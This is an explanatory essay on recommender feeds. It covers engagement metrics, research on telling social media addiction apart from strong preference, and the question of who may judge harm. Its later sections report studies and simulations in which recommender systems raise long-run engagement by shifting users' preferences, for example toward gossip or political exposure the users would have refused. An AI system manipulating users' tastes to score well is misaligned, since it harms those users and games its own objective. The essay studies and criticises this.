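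Other losses in engagement were temporary. After YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower at three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did the opposite, removing some quality scores, mostly ones against clickbait and pages full of adverts, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A company that stopped either test after three or four weeks would have misjudged the long-term effect on engagement.

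These cases concern item-quality scores, which are the same for every viewer, rather than what individual users say they want. The evidence on survey answers is thinner. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models of survey answers was associated with better long-term retention, but that other such models were not. The researchers know of no clear public evidence on this link, although they write more confidently in their summary that surveys can increase retention.

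Effects on broader measures are smaller still. Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people giving the top satisfaction rating by 0.5%. But when the company surveyed 100,000 people, it found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Even a survey of that size could have missed a small benefit, so companies usually use retention instead when choosing between two versions of a feed.

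How a company chooses its survey questions affects which stated preferences it measures. Suppose it tries twenty questions and keeps those whose answers predict that people will return. It will keep "Was this video funny?" if amused viewers come back, but it may well drop "Would you rather have been asleep?", because many of the people who answer yes will watch again the next night.

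## Can addiction be told apart from a strong preference?

People may return to an app the next night whether they loved the last session or wish they had gone to sleep instead. Two users, Ruth and Colin, could therefore have identical logs. Both watch clips from nine to eleven every night, twice as much as they did in the spring, and both went straight back to the app after a week's holiday without a signal. Ruth is learning to repair clocks from the clips, plans her evenings around them and would be sorry if they began to bore her. Colin means to stop at twenty past nine. He keeps arriving late for work because he is so tired, and he has promised his wife several times that he will cut down.

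Most people would call Colin addicted and Ruth keen. To back that up with evidence, a researcher first has to define addiction, and clinicians and economists define it differently.

### Two definitions of addiction

Clinicians look for impaired control and for behaviour that continues despite harm. DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, recognises gambling disorder on these grounds. It lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study and leaves out problematic use of social networks (Mennig, Tennie and Barke, 2020, *A psychometric approach to assessments of problematic use of online pornography*). The World Health Organization officially recognises gaming disorder. But its manual has no entry for social media addiction either, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025).

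Economists usually define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems, though Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction includes only habit formation. Habit formation means that using something today increases the desire to use it later. A person has a self-control problem if she uses more than she would have chosen in advance.

In a June 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues argue that the criteria for gambling disorder map closely onto these two components, but the match is looser because the economic definition has no threshold for harm. A woman who watches ten minutes more than she planned each night, and finds the app a little more appealing each time, meets the definition, but no clinician would treat her. Someone who follows a settled plan that wrecks his health doesn't meet it, although a clinician might worry about him a great deal. The advantage of the economic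 definition is that researchers can measure both components in minutes and dollars.

### Paying people to use their phones less

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song did this in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, recruited through adverts that didn't mention phones or social media. Participants installed software that recorded every five seconds which app they had open, but not what they were viewing in it. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day.

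To measure habit formation, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments ended, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that.

To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Using it was optional and unpaid. A new limit took effect the next day, so users couldn't raise it when tempted, though most could override it after a short wait. Use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. When the researchers offered to pay participants to go without the tool for three weeks, participants would have given up an average of $4.20 to keep it.

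People spent about half of the time freed by the limits on other apps on the same phone, where they had been less likely to set limits. The bonus caused no detectable shift to other apps. Both treatments reduced reports of losing sleep to the phone, using it mindlessly and finding it hard to put down. Reported benefits were two to three times as large among people who had initially scored higher for addiction or been keener to cut down. We would expect this if the treatments eased a real problem, but people who hope to change may also be more willing to report that they have.

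### From 22 minutes to 31% of use

The estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use comes from a model that combines the two results. In the model, a user plans how much time to spend on social media based on what an hour of it is worth to her. When the hour arrives, temptation adds a fixed amount to its appeal that she did not account for in her plan.

The bonus of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes, which shows how strongly people respond to money. The limits reduced use by 24 minutes in their first three weeks, a little over two-fifths as much. If the limits removed all temptation, as the researchers assume, then temptation increases use as much as a subsidy of about $1.09 an hour would.

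Habit then enlarges the effect. Judging by how the bonus wore off, an extra minute a day over three weeks adds 0.34 of a minute a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three after that, and less and less from then on. These amounts add up to about 0.49. If a user watches one minute more every day for good, habit adds another 0.49 of a minute, which strengthens the habit in turn. Removing temptation would therefore eventually cut use by

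24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day,

which is 31% of 153.

The limits never cut average use by 48 minutes a day during the experiment. The model predicted that their effect would grow as old habits weakened, from 24 minutes at first to about 41 in the last three weeks, but it shrank to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments, or that people lost some motivation. The 22 minutes were observed, while the 31% depends on a prediction that failed over twelve weeks. However, people often overrode their limits, so the tool probably left some temptation in place, and most of the researchers' alternative calculations gave larger figures.

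Individuals also differ widely from the average. Based on how tightly each participant set the limits, the researchers estimated that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of people, more than an hour for 32%, and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The average person's loss is small, at $4.62 over three weeks. The first minute beyond a user's plan is almost worth watching, while the last leaves her worse off at a rate of $1.09 an hour. Her loss over the 24 unplanned minutes averages half that rate, or 22 cents a day. The three-week total is close to the $4.20 that people would give up to keep the limits. But in this calculation someone with three times as much temptation loses nine times as much, so people like Colin could have serious losses even though the average is low. The calculation also leaves out any effect of months of heavy use on peace of mind or friendships,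 so the researchers say they can't give a full account of welfare.

Their June 2026 brief gives other reasons for caution. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, none was under 18, and the study took place in the first months of the pandemic. Short-video feeds have since spread to most platforms. The surveys also guided people through setting their limits, and the researchers expect that offering the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. However, weighting the sample to resemble American adults increases the estimated effect of self-control problems.

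All of these figures treat the plan a user makes in advance as her true preference. If she is right at 9.20 to want another clip, the 24 minutes are not excess, and what is classed as temptation in the model is partly enjoyment she failed to foresee. The experiment measures how far people's choices at different times differ, but valuing the loss requires assuming that the earlier choice is the right one. That assumption is supported here by the fact that most participants kept their limits for weeks. By then they had experienced many evenings under the limits, so they were no longer judging those evenings only in advance.

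### Smokers who look ahead

A smoker who plans ahead is not necessarily a rational addict. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Kőszegi show that a smoker with present bias can cut down before an announced tax rise takes effect, much as a rational addict would. Both expect to smoke less once the price goes up. Smoking now makes later cigarettes more enjoyable, but that matters less to someone who will soon smoke fewer of them.

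The reactions are not quite identical, and Gruber and Kőszegi showed how smokers' responses to tax rises at different distances in the future could reveal present bias. They had monthly smoking figures from the birth certificates of millions of American babies, which record whether the mother smoked. But their estimate of how smokers reacted before a tax rise was too imprecise to break down by how far off the rise was, so they could show that smokers look ahead but not whether they keep to their plans.

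The difference matters for policy. If smokers have present bias, a government should tax cigarettes for some of the harm smokers do to themselves, as well as for the harm they do to others. Gruber and Kőszegi value the life a smoker loses per pack at about $30, roughly 100 times the usual estimate of the cost to others. They calculate that even mild present bias would justify a tax at least a dollar a pack higher.

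They too judge welfare by a person's long-run preferences, but they also show that a small tax would benefit the smoker by the standards she holds at every moment. She loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less today, because she was nearly indifferent to smoking the last cigarette, and she gains from smoking less on all the later days. The argument covers only small measures, but those can be justified without deciding which self to trust.

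Phone users looked ahead much less than smokers did. The bonus group learned about the payments three weeks early and correctly predicted that they would still be using the apps less after the payments stopped. A fully forward-looking user would have cut down at once, by about 16 minutes a day, to make the paid weeks easier. In the second half of the waiting period, participants cut their use by 2 minutes a day. They knew about the habit but mostly ignored it when deciding how much to use the apps. This is evidence against Becker and Murphy's view that addicts plan carefully, but it doesn't show temptation, because a person can overlook the future without ever breaking a plan.

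### What might separate Ruth from Colin

Researchers have proposed several signs of addiction, and each has exceptions. The bonus experiment used persistence to detect habit formation. People who had cut down on the apps for a while kept using them less afterwards. A violinist shows the same pattern. Practice makes her play better and want to play more, and after three idle weeks she may play less. Ruth might watch less after a break because she had forgotten what the earlier episodes of a series on pendulums covered. Allcott and colleagues say that habit formation can reflect learning or investment that benefits the user.

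Demand for limits is better evidence, because a person who always keeps to her plans gains nothing by restricting herself. Gruber and Kőszegi separate aids that make it easier to go without cigarettes, which any smoker might want, from devices that make smoking worse, such as the rule in one study that smokers tear up a dollar bill for every cigarette beyond their daily limit. People might still accept a limit to please a researcher, or because they misread the question. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept their limits for weeks, and that those who set tighter limits also tended to score higher for addiction. But this test will miss Colin if he is sure every morning that he will stop on time that night. It may also wrongly identify the violinist as addicted, because she sets an alarm to avoid losing track of time and missing her bus.

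Use beyond intention is common among smokers. Gruber and Kőszegi cite a survey of American high-school students in their final year, in which 56% of the smokers said they would not be smoking in five years' time, but only 31% had quit by then. Phone users predict their own behavior more accurately. The control group in the phone study underestimated its future use by only 6 minutes a day, or about 4%, although it had been reminded of its recent average. Someone like Colin may know that he will watch until eleven, so a researcher has to ask how long he wants to watch as well as how long he expects to. Even then, exceeding an intention doesn't prove addiction, since a violinist who sits down to play for half an hour and plays for two hours may simply have had a better evening than she hoped for.

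Harm is central to the clinical definition, but people accept harm for many things they value. A dancer goes on dancing with damaged feet, and a new father gets up for his baby even though his sleep and work suffer badly. The harm may also have another cause. Esther Rincón, a psychologist, told Science Media Centre Spain that patients rarely come to a clinic because of Instagram. They usually come with another problem, such as anxiety, depression or a drug addiction, and the heavy use emerges later. If Colin is depressed, that could explain both his late nights and his late mornings. If he were retired, with no job to be late for, he might show no obvious harm but have just as little control.

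Another possible sign of addiction is that someone responds to a cue even when the reward is low. The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood describe a habit as something a familiar context sets off automatically, such as reaching for the phone on the sofa at nine o'clock. It can continue after the original reward has gone. A company could look for this by giving a random group of users a duller feed for a week. Users who come for the clips should leave sooner than those who open the app out of habit. But persisting when the reward is low doesn't always indicate addiction. A violinist may play dull scales at the same hour every day because they improve her playing. A man waiting for news from a hospital may check his phone fifty times and find nothing on forty-nine of them. Brushing one's teeth is also automatic and not much fun, but people don't consider it an addiction.

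Colin doesn't endorse his viewing and Ruth does, but a person can endorse a habit and still be addicted to it. Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with a craving that he couldn't resist if he tried. Ruth could be like him without knowing it. Suppose she takes a job that starts at six in the morning and now wants to be asleep by ten. If she stops watching, she was only keen on the clips, but if she tries and can't, she had less control than anyone could have seen while she was happy with her evenings.

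Control is therefore easiest to observe when a person has a reason to stop. The bonus gave participants one, and on average they cut their use a lot for a modest payment, which suggests that most people can cut down when they want to. Someone who didn't cut down might be like Ruth, who values an hour of clips at more than $2.50, or like Colin, who can't put the phone down. The researchers also asked people to choose between the bonus and a fixed payment. About a quarter said they wanted the bonus as an incentive to use their phones less, even if it might earn them less money. If one of these people then failed to cut down, a strong preference would be an unconvincing explanation.

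A short delay might also help tell the two apart. Allcott and colleagues randomly varied whether users who reached a limit could override it at once, after a wait of two, five or twenty minutes, or not at all. The researchers haven't yet published the comparison. If an urge fades within minutes, Colin may not come back after the wait, whereas Ruth will still want to see the end of the repair. Someone who likes the clips only mildly might not come back either, so returning would be better evidence of a strong preference than staying away would be of an addiction.

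Each sign has different exceptions, so combining the signs helps. Colin wants to stop, tries to, fails and suffers for it, which isn't true of the violinist, the dancer or the father. The combination still misses people who are content with an addiction or have given up fighting it.

### What questionnaires measure

Most researchers who study social media addiction use questionnaires rather than experiments of this kind. The best known is the Bergen scale. Its six questions cover six supposed components of addiction: how much the activity occupies a person's thoughts, whether she needs more and more of it, whether she uses it to change her mood, whether she relapses after cutting down, whether she feels bad without it, and whether it interferes with the rest of her life. The scale's creators wrote it for Facebook in 2012, choosing the six questions from a set of 18. They later adapted it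 by changing the word "Facebook", according to *Development and Validation of the Social Network Addiction Scale (SNAddS-6S)*.

Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020), in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, took questions from the Bergen scale and three similar ones, replaced social media with "spending time with friends", and gave the resulting 37 items to 807 people, most of them in Britain. This parody passed the checks that researchers usually report for a new addiction scale. People gave similar answers four weeks later, their scores rose with the hours they spent with friends, and high scorers also took more risks of various kinds. Under a lenient rule like those many studies use, people count as addicted if they answer "neither agree nor disagree" or higher on more than half of the items. By that rule, 69% of the participants were addicted to their friends,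 but only five people were under a strict rule that required such an answer on every item.

According to The Psychologist, the psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg reportedly coined the term "Internet Addiction Disorder" in 1995 for a satirical set of criteria that he posted online.

The parody is a strong objection to the lenient rule, which can count a neutral answer as a symptom. It is a weaker objection to the idea of social media addiction, because participants tended to agree that they thought about friends and sought them out (an average of 3.3 out of 5) but to disagree that they neglected sleep, work or family for them (2.4). A scale that counted only neglect would have classified far fewer people as addicted. Satchell and colleagues also mention an earlier satirical study of people who play Star Wars card games, in which regular players did not qualify as addicted, so these methods don't make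 every hobby look like an addiction.

Anderson and Wood used the Bergen scale to argue that people overestimate their own addiction. They surveyed 380 American adults who use Instagram, according to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025). Their results look very different from those of the phone study, which asked about smartphones in general and adapted some of its questions from the Bergen scale.

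| What the researchers counted | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Has at least one milder symptom "often" or "always" | Phone users, 2020 | 84% |
| Has at least one severe symptom "often" or "always" | Phone users, 2020 | 41% |
| Agrees at least somewhat that she is addicted | Instagram users | 18% |
| Substantially agrees that she is addicted | Instagram users | 5% |
| Has enough symptoms to be at risk of addiction | Instagram users | 2% |

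Some of the difference arises because Instagram is only one of the things people do on a phone, but where researchers draw the line for addiction also matters a great deal. Anderson says in Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech* that the true rate is probably even lower than the last figure in the table, because a professional would not diagnose everyone at risk with addiction.

The claim that people overestimate their addiction assumes that the scale is right. If the cut-offs are as arbitrary as Satchell and colleagues argue, the 2% figure is arbitrary too and can't show that 18% is too high. The 2% is also only about eight people. Many of those who call themselves addicted may just mean that they use Instagram more than they would like to. In that sense, 18% is not surprising, since more than half of the participants in the phone study said they used their phones too much.

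Anderson and Wood's second finding is more useful. They suspected that people had learned the word "addiction" from the news, where they found 4,383 articles mentioning "social media addiction" and only 50 mentioning "social media habit". So they recruited another 824 Instagram users and asked some of them to read an official warning that heavy use is addictive, and to think about their own addictive use. Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* (2026) reports that after two minutes of this, people felt less in control, blamed both themselves and the app more, and recalled more failed attempts to cut down.

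The article's title overstates the result, because the experiment measured feelings and memories straight afterwards, not later Instagram use. But the result is a problem for every test that relies on asking people whether they can stop. If Colin has just read that his app is addictive, he may report less control than he would have the day before. Scores on scales of problematic use also match recorded use poorly. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a scale that only tracked recorded use would give Ruth and Colin the same score.

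### The case for keeping the word

Clinicians who defend the idea of social media addiction point to their patients. Rincón says that she and her colleagues see very serious cases, including children who are failing at school and in conflict with their families. She considers these cases real, even though the lack of an official diagnosis makes it hard to say where heavy use ends and addiction begins. She draws the line where a habit becomes a need. Colin has crossed it if he grows restless and irritable on a night without his phone and needs longer and longer sessions to get the same relief. But Ruth would also miss her clips, as most people would miss their friends, so the line depends on how bad the feeling is and how it affects the rest of the person's life.

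Natalia Martín-María, another psychologist interviewed by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that drug addicts may take a long time to recognise that they have a problem, if they ever do. Colin might then underestimate his addiction, and a questionnaire he fills in himself would miss it. She also notes that Anderson and Wood's participants had an average age of 44, so we can't draw conclusions about teenagers from the study.

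Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, takes a position between the two camps in a newsletter quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026). She thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop even though their use seriously impairs their lives, but is the wrong word for the vast majority of users. She argues that applying it to everyone would weaken the case for holding platforms responsible, because it shifts attention from how companies design their products to what is wrong with each user.

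Nesi's position fits the evidence best. It also explains how self-control problems could account for a large part of all use even though very few people qualify as addicts. The economists add up the minutes of use due to self-control problems, including an occasional fifteen minutes from people whose lives are going well, whereas clinicians count patients. Even a small share of users can be many people. More than five billion people use social media, so if 2% of them were at risk, that would be more than 100 million people, though a survey of 380 Americans can't establish that rate.

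In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues apply the distinction to app features rather than people, so a company ranking a feed may not need to diagnose anyone. They call a feature addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. A merely engaging feature makes users want to allow themselves more time. Autoplay could be engaging for one user and addictive for another, and a company could find out by asking each of them in the morning whether to leave it on that night.

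## What if the recommender changes the preferences it is judged by?

A company that asks users in the morning whether to leave autoplay on that night judges its product by their morning preferences. But the product may have shaped those preferences. A user who found autoplay irritating when she joined may sincerely want it on after a year. A feed might change what a person likes, as well as making the app a habit, and every measure that depends on that person's preferences would then change too.

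### Finding a taste or creating one

A recommender trained to raise engagement over several months can succeed by learning what a user likes, or by showing her things that shift her tastes towards whatever is easiest to supply. This shift can happen without any engineer intending it. If users who see certain posts in October click more in November, training will favour those posts, whatever the reason for the extra clicks.

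Suppose a user likes woodworking lessons, but there are few good ones. She dislikes clips of celebrities quarrelling, which never run out, but she would come to like them after watching them for a month. The table shows how she would rate a month of each, where 0 means she would be just as happy with no feed.

| | Month of lessons | Month of quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| As she is in October | 5 | −6 |
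| As she would be after a month of quarrels | 1 | 20 |

Her ratings for two months of lessons would total 5 + 5 = 10. Her ratings for two months of quarrels would total 14, with −6 in October, while she still dislikes them, and 20 in November. A recommender that maximises her ratings over the two months therefore shows her the quarrels. By December she likes her feed and would be sorry to get the lessons back. If someone had described the plan to her in October, she would have rated it −12 and refused.

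The company in this example measures satisfaction perfectly and aims at nothing else, so better surveys wouldn't prevent the problem. Planning only one month ahead would, because the lessons score higher in October. But *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that short planning can also do harm. A recommender that considers only the next click will favour clickbait, which reduces users' trust, and YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid that. The paper also proves a result for simple cases in which a person can change only once and can't change back. If she is easier to satisfy after the change, a recommender that plans far enough ahead does better by changing her. Even if the changed user rated quarrels at only 6 a month, they would overtake the lessons in total after a year.

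If a recommender gets poor results with a user in October and excellent results in November, the log may not show whether it changed her preferences. The recommendations may have given her a taste for gossip, or she may have always liked it and needed a month to find out whose quarrels interested her. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he sees his friends in the cover photos. If both are reading about federal politics a year later, the articles may have given Bob an interest that Alice had from the start.

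### Which self should judge

When a user's preferences change, a company that wants to serve her has to decide which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for deciding this and find that each either permits influence that seems objectionable or rules out too much.

One standard is to judge each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. It gives the quarrels the higher score, 14 to 10. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on long-run engagement in effect use this standard, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. In their example, a different Bob would rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once he believed them he would rate each further one at +100. Over three or more recommendations, turning him into a conspiracy theorist therefore scores higher than leaving him alone.

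Judging everything by the person's final preferences is even more permissive. The quarrels now score higher, 40 to 10, because the person's displeasure in October no longer counts. Any survey that asks people in December whether they are glad about their year has this weakness.

One remedy is to judge by the preferences she started with, which favour the lessons by 10 to −12. But if Bob already believed the conspiracy theories when the company first measured his preferences, this standard would favour keeping him that way, and drawing him back if he began to doubt. The standard can also make a person miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's case of Derek, who wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it until an AI assistant urges him on, then finds he dislikes the life. An assistant that served only his original ambition would keep urging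 him to write.

The company could instead use the preferences she would have developed without the recommender. That lets her change her mind on her own, but it gives the company no credit for helping her become better than she otherwise would have. It also wouldn't protect Derek, since he would have kept his ambition if nobody had encouraged him. A stricter rule would forbid the recommender to alter the course of her preferences at all, but in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, the recommender can follow that rule only by doing nothing. Treating one set of preferences as correct, such as those she would have with full information, gives a clear answer, but somebody has to decide which set that is.

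Under their most cautious proposal, a recommender passes only if it does at least as well as no recommender by every set of preferences the user could come to have. Among the recommenders that pass, the company chooses one that it can't improve by one set of preferences without making it worse by another. In the example, the lessons pass, with 10 from the October user and 2 from the changed one, and the quarrels fail. But suppose the changed user would rate a month of lessons at −1 instead of 1. The lessons would then fail too, and the company would have to switch off the feed because of preferences the user would develop only if it showed the quarrels. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule may often leave inaction as the only choice.

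They also point out that the same numbers can describe a welcome change. Suppose the recommender shows the user opera instead of quarrels. She dreads a month of it, is in a bad temper throughout October, and loves it by November. Many people would side with her later self and attribute her October objection to ignorance. The ratings are identical in both cases, so whatever makes one change better than the other must be something else, either what she came to like or how she came to like it.

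### Sour grapes and music lessons

The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this problem with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If welfare is getting what one wants, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. Philosophers call a preference formed this way an adaptive preference, and Elster argued that it can't justify the arrangement that produced it. If people's wants adapted completely to whatever they got, every arrangement would satisfy them, so their satisfaction would be no reason to choose one over another.

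A feed could produce sour grapes by leaving things out. A user who never sees a long documentary may come to think documentaries are dull, and her lack of interest then seems to confirm that the ranking was right. The woodworker's case is slightly different because she gains a desire as well as losing one. Christoph Fehige, a German philosopher, holds that creating a desire and then satisfying it does no good, since all that matters is that people don't have frustrated desires. On that view, the woodworker's pleasure in November would count for nothing. But a music teacher who gave her pupils a love of Bach would also have done them no good, which is hard to believe.

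Elster didn't object to people deliberately changing their desires. A Stoic or a Buddhist who sets out to want less shapes her own character, whereas the fox's desire changes without his noticing. By this test, a user who follows opera accounts to learn to like opera is in charge of the change, unlike one who slides from woodworking to quarrels. Yet people pick up most of their tastes in food and humour from family and friends without noticing, and few feel wronged.

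Defenders of recommenders can build on this. Brown argues that people have always been shaped partly by what others recommend. In Brown's example, a mother asks her brash son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month. Her question may change what he wants, but hardly anyone would call it manipulation. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that schools and public health campaigns deliberately change people's preferences, and they consider some influence from software unavoidable.

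This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a recommender should leave preferences exactly as it found them, but it doesn't excuse the quarrels. The mother gives her son a reason he can weigh and reject, and she gains nothing if he becomes easier to please.

### Preferences about changing

If some changes are welcome and others aren't, a company needs a way to tell them apart. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest listing a few "safe shifts" and flagging any recommender that moves people far from them. One safe shift is no change at all. Another is the change users would undergo if they saw random recommendations, which stands in for life without a recommender. This is a crude substitute, since a month of random posts might change a person too.

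Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that no baseline of this kind can show whether a shift is welcome. A user who wanted to get into opera and a user who didn't may move equally far from where random recommendations would have left them. They differ in their meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences, which are close to Frankfurt's second-order desires.

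People also have preferences about what they will like in future. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that kept mushroom recipes from him would make it harder for him to change that. People also care how their preferences change, and *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls this a preference-change preference. He might be happy to learn to like mushrooms from a patient cook, but furious to discover that an advertiser had spent a year influencing him. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models people who act on such preferences by ignoring some recommendations to stop their opinions drifting.

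Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should ask users for consent. If it could predict how an item would change a user, it could tell her before she watched, much as film ratings warn viewers about violence. It could also show her what it has inferred about her. A user who learns that the software has classified her as a fan of 1970s musicals can say that watching one was a one-off.

The argument convincingly shows that measuring the size of a shift isn't enough, but consent would be hard to get. One clip hardly changes anyone, so a warning would have to cover months of viewing, and nobody can yet predict how those months will change a particular person. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a recommender could influence meta-preferences too. They think these are more stable than ordinary preferences, which would make them harder to influence, but they don't say how much harder.

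Kanwal and Tran try to set limits that don't depend on a single answer from the user. They would let software pursue her well-being only within several constraints. One limits the total conflict that builds up over time between her immediate wants, goals, sense of who she is and values. Another limits how far she would reject what happened when she looks back on it at the end. They also want to limit how much the software influences her and to protect her from false beliefs.

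When the woodworker looks back in December, she approves of the quarrels, so the second constraint doesn't protect her. The first may protect her if she still values learning a craft, because that conflicts with spending her evenings on gossip. If her values have changed too, there is no conflict, and only the bound on influence remains. But a bound tight enough to prevent the quarrels would also prevent the opera.

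### Simulated users

Most of the evidence that recommenders would exploit changing tastes comes from simulations. Kasirzadeh and Evans used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most reward. Their recommender showed each simulated user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for every click. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning their political leaning. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. In the simulation, seeing posts from the other side makes users like their own side's posts more, so the recommender got more clicks when it returned to left-wing posts. It exploited every type of user in this way except the centrist.

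The researchers programmed the simulated users to react that way, drawing loosely on studies of polarisation. The result therefore shows that software can find such a strategy without anyone suggesting it, but not that real users would react the same way.

In a 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a company could detect how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. They trained a model on old logs of what users had seen and chosen, then used it to predict how preferences would change under recommenders those users had never used. The table shows the value of the same viewing under three sets of preferences: the users' preferences as they changed along the way, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under random recommendations.

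| What the recommender maximised | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement, with the other two columns counted equally | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-run engagement performed best when judged by the preferences it had helped to form and worst when judged by the other two. Counting all three reduced engagement by about 30% and removed most of the damage. The model trained on logs also ranked the recommenders with and without this correction correctly, although it had no direct data on anyone's preferences.

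But Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which shifting people's tastes would improve the recommender's results. Their simulated users drift towards tastes they expect to be easy to satisfy, and become more predictable as they approach certain tastes. The method also requires a designer to specify in advance how preferences lead to choices. If the designer treats every choice as a sign of liking, the model will count growing temptation as a growing taste.

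Other researchers have simulated users with language models instead of hand-written rules. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 such agents used a film site that recommended only action and horror. After more than 20 pages of scrolling, they tended to rate those genres higher and very different genres lower. Psychologists have found that people often come to like what they see repeatedly, but a language model may have learned that pattern from text about people, so the simulation adds little evidence that people respond this way.

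### Real users

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how far recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. Field studies mostly record consumption. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study in which customers bought more songs, and their purchases became more alike, after they got a recommendation add-on for Apple's iTunes. The add-on may have changed their taste in music or shown them songs they would have liked all along. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse* (2023) comes closer to measuring changes in preference with Barrier-to-Exit, a measure meant to capture how hard a recommender makes it for people to change their preferences. It applies the measure to Amazon's book recommendations, but outsiders can see only a biased fraction of the data Amazon's software uses.

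*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence, from an attempt by one of China's largest short-video platforms to get users to go to bed. In spring 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of users, it ranked these clips higher between one and five in the morning until one had appeared in the user's feed. Only 18% of this group saw a clip, compared with 2% of other users. Yet the group's late-night use rose by 14.75% that week, and eight weeks later it was still 3.6% higher than other users'.

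Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrities, and corrected its estimate from their response to the clips. Afterwards it gave more space to categories that celebrity fans also tend to see, such as games and anime. Live streams, which the change in ranking didn't affect, gained no viewing time. This is good evidence that the campaign changed the software, but the users may have changed too. They became more likely to watch what the platform recommended in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a better choice of videos within each category, though they can't fully rule out that the clips made people fonder of the platform.

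Their explanation also assumes that each user's taste existed before the software discovered it. But someone who saw more gaming videos for eight weeks might have acquired a taste for them during that time, and the platform's figures would look much the same either way.

Researchers could separate these explanations better by randomly giving people different feeds for several months, then offering everyone the same choice of films or magazines away from the platform. If the groups chose differently, the feeds would have changed what people wanted, or at least what they knew about. At the start, the researchers could also ask participants which new tastes they would welcome and which they would rather not acquire. They could then count how many people acquired a taste they had wanted to avoid, including those now glad to have it.

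## Who may decide which engagement counts as harm?

Even if researchers ran that experiment and found that a feed had given thousands of people tastes they had hoped to avoid, someone would still have to decide whether the feed had harmed them and whether anyone should step in. A user can think she is spending her evenings badly and still not want a company, a judge or the European Commission to stop her.

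### Free choices and unfree ones

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. If she is harming only herself, people may advise her, argue with her or beg her to stop, but they may not force her. One practical reason he gave was that when the public interferes in someone's private life, it will usually do so wrongly and in the wrong place.

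Mill knew that private habits often affect other people. He thought the state should not punish a man simply for being drunk, but should punish a policeman who is drunk on duty. By the same reasoning, Colin's employer may sack him for arriving late, but the state may not take away the clips that keep him up.

Mill allowed force for a person's own good in one kind of case. A passer-by may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the man knows the bridge is risky and still wants to cross, he may cross.

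The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). He used the term soft paternalism for protecting people from choices they do not make freely, perhaps because they are misinformed, drunk or under pressure. Hard paternalism overrides free choices. Feinberg accepted only the soft kind. One patient might ask for a drug because he wrongly believes it is harmless, while another knows it will damage his health and thinks the pleasure is worth it. Soft paternalism allows a doctor to refuse the first patient but gives no reason to refuse the second.

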